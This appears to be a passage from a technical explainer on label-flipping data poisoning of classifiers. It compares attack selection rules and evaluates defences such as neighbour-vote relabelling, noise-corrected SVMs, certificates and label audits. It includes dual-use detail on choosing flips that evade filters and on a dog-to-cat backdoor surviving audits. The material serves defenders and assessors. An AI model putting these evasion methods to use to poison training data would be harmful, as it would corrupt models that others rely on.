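| Share of examples ranked at random | Nearest-first flips needed | Furthest-first flips needed |
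|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 29% |
| Half | 62% | 38% |
| All | 50% | 50% |

In this model, better knowledge makes a furthest-first attack stronger and a nearest-first attack weaker. An attacker who follows the common advice to flip points near the boundary would do more damage with a worse surrogate, because more of the flips would accidentally land farther from the boundary.

An attacker who wants to shift the boundary slightly in one direction, such as a spammer who flips only borderline spam, needs to know where the boundary is. With an inaccurate surrogate model, the attacker could waste many flips on points far from the real boundary. Against a tuned Gaussian SVM, a better estimate of distance from the boundary may not help much with either distance-based rule, because both performed poorly even when the attacker had full knowledge. Knowing which examples the SVM treats as similar would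 probably be more useful.

### A fair test of what knowledge is worth

To measure how much knowledge helps an attacker, a tester should give every attacker the same training set, flip budget and set of labels they can flip, and vary one piece of knowledge at a time. For example, the tester should compare an attacker who has only half the training data with a fully informed attacker who can flip labels only in that half. Otherwise the result would mix the effect of knowing less with the effect of having fewer labels to choose from.

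The test should include random, nearest-first and furthest-first selection, and an attack that chooses the labels to flip jointly. All the attackers should follow the same rule for assigning the wrong class. The tester should train each victim on the altered labels in the same way as the clean model, including any tuning, and measure errors on separate examples with correct labels. Repeating the test with different random starting points for both surrogate and victim would show whether a difference is larger than the usual variation between runs.

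Lu and colleagues tested two attacks that add altered images and found that larger training sets were harder to damage, even when the share of poison stayed at 3%. A tester who simulates a weaker attacker by giving it less data should therefore keep the victim's training set at full size.

The share of the gain that survives a loss of knowledge is

(surrogate attack − random flips) / (fully informed attack − random flips)

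where each term is the damage to the same victim. Using FLIP's success rates for illustration, an attacker with 80% of the training images keeps 97% of the gain over random flips. With 40% of the images, the attacker keeps 56%, and with 20%, nothing. This ratio is misleading when the fully informed attack does less damage than random flips, as nearest-first selection did on SVMs in 2012. In that case, the tester should compare the error rates directly.

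## What defences catch and what they miss

In nearly all the tests described so far, the altered labels were used for training unchecked. An owner can first apply label sanitisation, which means finding suspicious labels and correcting or removing them before training. This changes which flips are worth making for an attacker.

### Damage and detectability

A blatant spam email labelled "legitimate" stands out because every similar email is labelled "spam". Honest labellers disagree about borderline newsletters, so a wrong label on one doesn't stand out. Points near the decision boundary can therefore be a better choice for an attacker when the owner checks the data, even if they are a poor choice when the owner doesn't.

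How much an attacker gains by flipping near points instead of distant ones depends on the check. In the simple linear model used earlier, the nearest 10% of points account for 1% of the total distance from the boundary, and the furthest 10% account for 19%. Even a check that misses every near flip would have to catch about 95% of the distant flips before the two groups contributed equally to reversing the classifier. If it catches fewer, the distant flips still contribute more. This calculation assumes that the flips come equally from both classes. If they all come from one class, flips near the boundary can shift it even when the check catches far fewer distant flips.

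In *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019) showed the trade-off between doing damage and resembling genuine data in a small experiment with two overlapping classes. They trained a network to generate training points that carry one class's label and damage a logistic regression classifier. A setting controlled how closely the points had to resemble genuine members of that class. With no such requirement, the points ended up far from the overlap between the classes, and the attack was very effective. With a moderate requirement, they moved into the overlap and did less damage. With resemblance as the only aim, they matched the genuine class. The experiment used generated points rather than flipped labels, and the researchers expect a different pattern for a non-linear classifier.

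### Relabelling by a vote of the neighbours

Paudice and colleagues designed a defence for the deep flips that they expected from their own attack. For each training example, it works as follows:

1. Find the k nearest other examples.
2. Calculate what share of them has the most common label.
3. If that share is at least a threshold η, which the owner sets between 0.5 and 1, give the example that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

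The owner can repeat the procedure until no label changes. The table applies it to three invented emails with k = 5. The attacker has flipped the first two from spam to legitimate, and the third really is legitimate.

| Email | Neighbours' labels | Result with η = 0.8 | Result with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip deep inside the spam class | 5 spam | Corrected | Corrected |
| Flip near the boundary | 3 spam, 2 legitimate | Stays wrong | Corrected |
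| Honest email near the boundary | 3 spam, 2 legitimate | Stays right | Becomes wrong |

The filter cannot distinguish between the last two emails because both are labelled "legitimate" and have the same mix of neighbours. Any threshold that corrects one label will also change the other.

With two classes, the most common label among an example's neighbours always has at least half of the votes, so setting η to 0.5 gives every example, suspicious or not, its neighbours' majority label. Paudice and colleagues used this setting to defend the linear classifiers they had attacked with their own greedy search.

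| Dataset | Error with 20% flipped, no defence | Error with 20% flipped, after relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.8 times the clean error | Similar to the clean error |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 6.0 times | Very slightly above the clean error |
| Spam | 4.5 times | Similar to the clean error |

This is a strong result against that attack, but the attack was not designed to get around the defence. Paudice and colleagues leave two cases to future work: attackers who try to stay inconspicuous, and groups of flips that support one another. The model's owner in their experiment also had 100 trusted examples for choosing k, as many as were in the training set, and could have trained on those instead. The defence makes more sense when the owner has a few hundred trusted labels and many thousands of untrusted ones.

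On the breast-cancer data, a larger k worked better when many labels were wrong, and a smaller k worked slightly better when few or none were. Raising η weakened the defence because the filter changed fewer labels.

### The cost to honest labels

The filter does most of its harm where the classes overlap. Suppose that 60% of the emails in some region are spam, all the labels are correct, and the filter uses 11 neighbours. It changes about 45% of the labels in that region with η = 0.5 and about 5% with η = 0.8.

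Many of the filter's changes to honest labels hardly matter, because the vote usually assigns the likelier class, which is also the best prediction for that point. Paudice and colleagues expect the filter to relabel a similar share of honest points in each class, so the errors should roughly balance. Without an attack, relabelling made their classifiers only slightly worse.

The balance fails when one class is much rarer than the other. If 10% of the emails in a region are legitimate, most of an email's 11 neighbours will be spam more than 99.9% of the time. With η = 0.5, the filter would relabel nearly all the legitimate emails there as spam. A rare class that is not the majority in any region could disappear from the training data even without an attacker. The three datasets in the test were less lopsided than this; the least balanced, breast cancer, had 212 examples of one class and 357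 of the other.

### Flips close to the other class

Muñoz-González and colleagues tested label flips designed to be hard to detect, using a classifier trained to tell handwritten threes from fives. They took images of one digit and relabelled those closest to the average image of the other. Before training, a filter compared each image with 500 trusted images of its labelled digit and removed it if it lay unusually far from them. The filter's threshold was meant to keep 95% of genuine images.

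The paper compares these flips with images from its generator. When the generated images made up 40% of the training set, the network's error rose from 2.5% to more than 12%. The flips also raised the error despite the filter, but by less. The paper shows this increase only in a graph, and it was probably under ten percentage points at an enormous poisoning budget.

The flips also caused more threes to be read as fives and more fives to be read as threes, whereas the generated images increased only one of these errors. If the flips had simply shifted the boundary one way, only one kind of error should have increased.

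The comparison doesn't measure the trade-off because it included no distant or random flips under the same filter. The paper also doesn't report how many of the near flips the filter removed, so the limited damage could mean that few of them survived or that the survivors were fairly harmless. Closeness to another class's average is only a rough guide to closeness to the boundary.

The filter rejected about 5% of genuine images, as intended, but a smaller share of the generated malicious images whenever the generator had to imitate genuine ones. The same happened with a stricter threshold that rejected 10% of genuine images. A filter that looks for outliers tends to keep ordinary-looking examples, even mislabelled ones.

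### The noise-corrected SVM

An owner can also keep every label and make training less sensitive to wrong ones. Biggio and colleagues proposed this for SVMs in 2011, in the same paper as their attack. Their correction assumes each label has the same independent chance μ of being wrong.

Apart from the intercept, SVM training uses the labels only in terms of the form yᵢ yⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). If two labels each have a chance μ of being wrong, their expected product is (1 − 2μ)² times the product of the correct labels. The label-noise correction multiplies the terms for pairs of different examples by this factor, which is 0.64 when μ is 0.1, and leaves each example's term with itself unchanged. This penalises large weights on single examples relatively more, so the SVM spreads its weights over more of the training set and a single wrong label has less influence.

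Flips chosen by an attacker break the assumption, because the attacker can concentrate them. In the earlier example, the attacker relabelled 11 of 20 nearly identical emails. With C = 1, and ignoring the intercept and all other emails, an ordinary SVM gives the group a score of −1, where a positive score would be correct. The corrected SVM with μ = 0.1 gives it −1.05. Both misclassify all 20 emails, because spreading the weights evenly can't help when most of the labels in the group are wrong.

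The example shows how the correction fails, but not how often an attacker on a limited budget could make it fail. The optimised attack that Xiao and colleagues published in 2012 suggests that this needn't take many flips. Against uncorrected Gaussian-kernel SVMs, the attack needed on average less than half as many flips as random selection. An owner who sets μ to the expected share of wrong labels is preparing for random flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that many learning methods cope well with random label noise, but that robustness to chosen flips is harder to achieve, both in theory and in practice.

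### Certificates from random label flips

A certificate gives a number of labels that can be flipped anywhere in the training set without changing a particular prediction. It doesn't depend on spotting wrong labels, so it still holds when flips near the boundary look like honest mistakes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues obtain certificates by randomised smoothing. Imagine training a classifier many times, each time flipping every training label with a small probability q, and letting all the resulting classifiers vote on one input. If the winning class gets a share p of the votes, no set of r flips can change the winner as long as

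r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q / (1 − q)))

If 99.9% of the classifiers vote for the same label, the formula guarantees the prediction against only one flip by the attacker when q = 0.1, but against 34 when q = 0.4. The extra random flipping at a higher q also makes the classifiers disagree more, so 99.9% of them would agree on few inputs. The owner has to find a value of q that balances the two effects.

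Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all these classifiers by calculating a bound on the vote share directly. They can do this because they use the least-squares classifier described earlier, whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels. Their guarantee is therefore certain, whereas one based on a sample of trained classifiers would only be very probable. It covers only the least-squares classifier, so the features have to come from unlabelled data or from a network trained on other labels.

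| Task | Training labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 81.3% of test images correct and certified against 23 flips (1.3% of labels) |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50% correct and certified against 175 flips (0.35%); above chance up to 427 flips |
| Handwritten ones and sevens | 13,007 | 94.5% accuracy without an attack, against 99.1% for an undefended network |

Up to 23 flips per image were enough to reverse nearly every prediction of the undefended dog-and-fish classifier, so the smoothed one is far more robust. But the last row shows that certification can also lower ordinary accuracy by several points.

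### Exact certificates and voting ensembles

Another way to get certificates is to split the training set into separate parts, train one classifier on each part, and let the classifiers vote. A flipped label can then affect only one vote. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote for spam and 200 vote for newsletter, an attacker needs about 250 flips to close the gap, even if one flip is always enough to change a classifier's vote.

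That last assumption is usually too pessimistic for classifiers trained on large parts of the training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* calculates how many label flips it would take to change each classifier's vote, then combines these numbers. The table gives the number of flips that at least half of the correctly classified test images withstand, for small and large ensembles.

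| Dataset | Few classifiers | Many classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 flips (10 classifiers) | 173 flips (1,000 classifiers) |
| MNIST | 356 flips (12 classifiers) | 82 flips (1,200 classifiers) |

Splitting the data more finely reduced robustness in these tests, although with weaker regularisation more parts helped at first. A single classifier trained on all of CIFAR-10 did better still and kept some useful certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. An earlier method that assumed one flip per vote couldn't certify any image beyond 500 flips.

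The word "exact" applies fully only to infinitely wide networks, which behave like kernel methods. A real network approaches this behaviour as its layers get wider. The single-classifier result also relies on an SVM with a C so small that every training example gets the same weight, whatever its label. The prediction is then a vote weighted by similarity, which is somewhat less accurate. The noise-corrected SVM with a Gaussian kernel reduces to the same kind of vote when μ is ½, if one again ignores the intercept.

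The certified budgets are small. On CIFAR-10, 219 flips are 0.44% of the labels, while most of the attacks described earlier used between 5% and 30%. However, certificates allow for a different set of flips for each input, while an untargeted attacker must use one set for all of them, so the accuracy that remains after 219 flips could be well above the certified figure. Beyond the certified number of flips, the owner has no guarantee.

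### Auditing labels and retraining

Dey and Islam tested several ways of auditing labels by deleting suspicious examples, retraining the network and attacking the result. Because they studied the FLIP backdoor, they measured how often a trigger still worked rather than how much overall error had risen. Their numbers therefore don't apply to untargeted attacks, but defences against those attacks can also be judged by testing the retrained network.

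Their best audit against an unsuspecting attacker compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average features of every class, and flags images that fit another class better than the one on their label. The table shows three audits of a backdoor that makes the model classify dogs as cats. Each audit could delete up to 2,728 of the 50,000 training images. Without any deletion, the backdoor worked on about 95% of triggered images.

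| Audit | AUROC | Backdoor success after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neighbours that disagree with the label | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning, a standard tool for finding label errors | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Comparison with class averages | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The audit with the lowest detection score (AUROC) produced the safest network. AUROC measures how well an audit ranks all 50,000 images, but the owner deletes only the top-ranked ones. Dey and Islam also found that catching more flips eventually stopped reducing the attack's success, so even a better detection rate among the deleted images wouldn't necessarily mean a safer network.

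The audits ranked differently when the attacker knew about them. In the dog-to-cat attack, when the attacker chose flips with a particular audit in mind, the comparison with class averages found 1.4% of the flips and the neighbour check found 58.5%. An assessor who tests filters only against attackers unaware of them may therefore choose the one that an informed attacker can evade more easily.

The experiment also supports the idea that wrong labels are harder to detect where classes overlap. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class would still match most of their neighbours if they carried the other class's label. For trucks relabelled as deer, the count was zero. Deleting 2,981 images cut that backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2% and brought ordinary accuracy almost back to its clean level. For three pairs of more similar classes, the counts ranged from 72 to 265, and the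 backdoor still worked on about 24% of triggered images after the audit. However, the contrast rests on one pair with a count of zero, and among the other three pairs, the backdoor wasn't consistently more successful when the count was higher.

This kind of audit takes little compute, since computing the features took about 8% of the time needed to train the network once. But all the tests used CIFAR-10 and one network design. DINOv2 already handles such photographs well, and its features may group medical scans or industrial images much less cleanly.

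### What an assessor should check

An assessor needs held-out examples whose labels come from a source the attacker can't tamper with. If the same labelling firm supplied the training and test labels, a classifier that has learned the firm's wrong labels may score well. The held-out set must also be large enough to reveal a rise in error. With a true error of 3%, the standard error of the estimate is 1.7 percentage points for 100 examples and 0.5 for 1,000. A rise from 3% to 6% could easily go unnoticed with 100 examples.

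Defenders should measure error for each class, because overall accuracy can hide the failure of a rare one. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) attacked a network that identifies vehicles by sound. Trucks made up about 2.7% of the recordings, so misclassifying all of them would lower overall accuracy by at most about 2.7 percentage points. After 48 trucks (0.5% of the dataset) were relabelled as cars, the network classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

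The measured figures should be treated with caution. The 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. The network was weak before the attack, since always answering "car" would have scored 84.4%. A further test is reported to have flipped the labels of 192 trucks, although the training set held only roughly 182. The limit of 2.7 points follows from arithmetic and doesn't depend on these results. A random sample of 1,000 recordings would contain only about 27 trucks, so the assessor should sample rare classes separately.

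Repeat labelling helps most with ambiguous items, where filters perform worst. Suppose honest labellers get 20% of borderline emails wrong and 1% of clear ones, and that their mistakes are independent. The table shows how often a majority vote gives the wrong label if one labeller always lies.

| Labellers | Borderline emails | Clear emails |
|---|---|---|
| Three, all honest | 10% | Under 0.1% |
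| Three, one dishonest | 36% | 2% |
| Five, one dishonest | 18% | Under 0.1% |

Two extra labels per email halve the dishonest labeller's effect on borderline emails but would mostly be wasted on clear ones. The repeated labels also let the owner compare labellers. Honest mistakes on borderline emails should go in both directions, so a labeller deserves a closer look if nearly all their disagreements with colleagues involve marking as "legitimate" what the others marked as spam.

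Finally, the assessor should simulate attacks that flip different shares of the labels, for example 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, up to the largest share a real attacker could flip. The selection rules can be the same as in the test of attacker knowledge described earlier, plus one that flips the nearest points of a single class. The assessor should run the owner's usual filter on the altered labels before each retraining, to measure the damage that remains after filtering. Running the same filter on unaltered labels shows how many of them it changes and how much it reduces accuracy when there is no attack.
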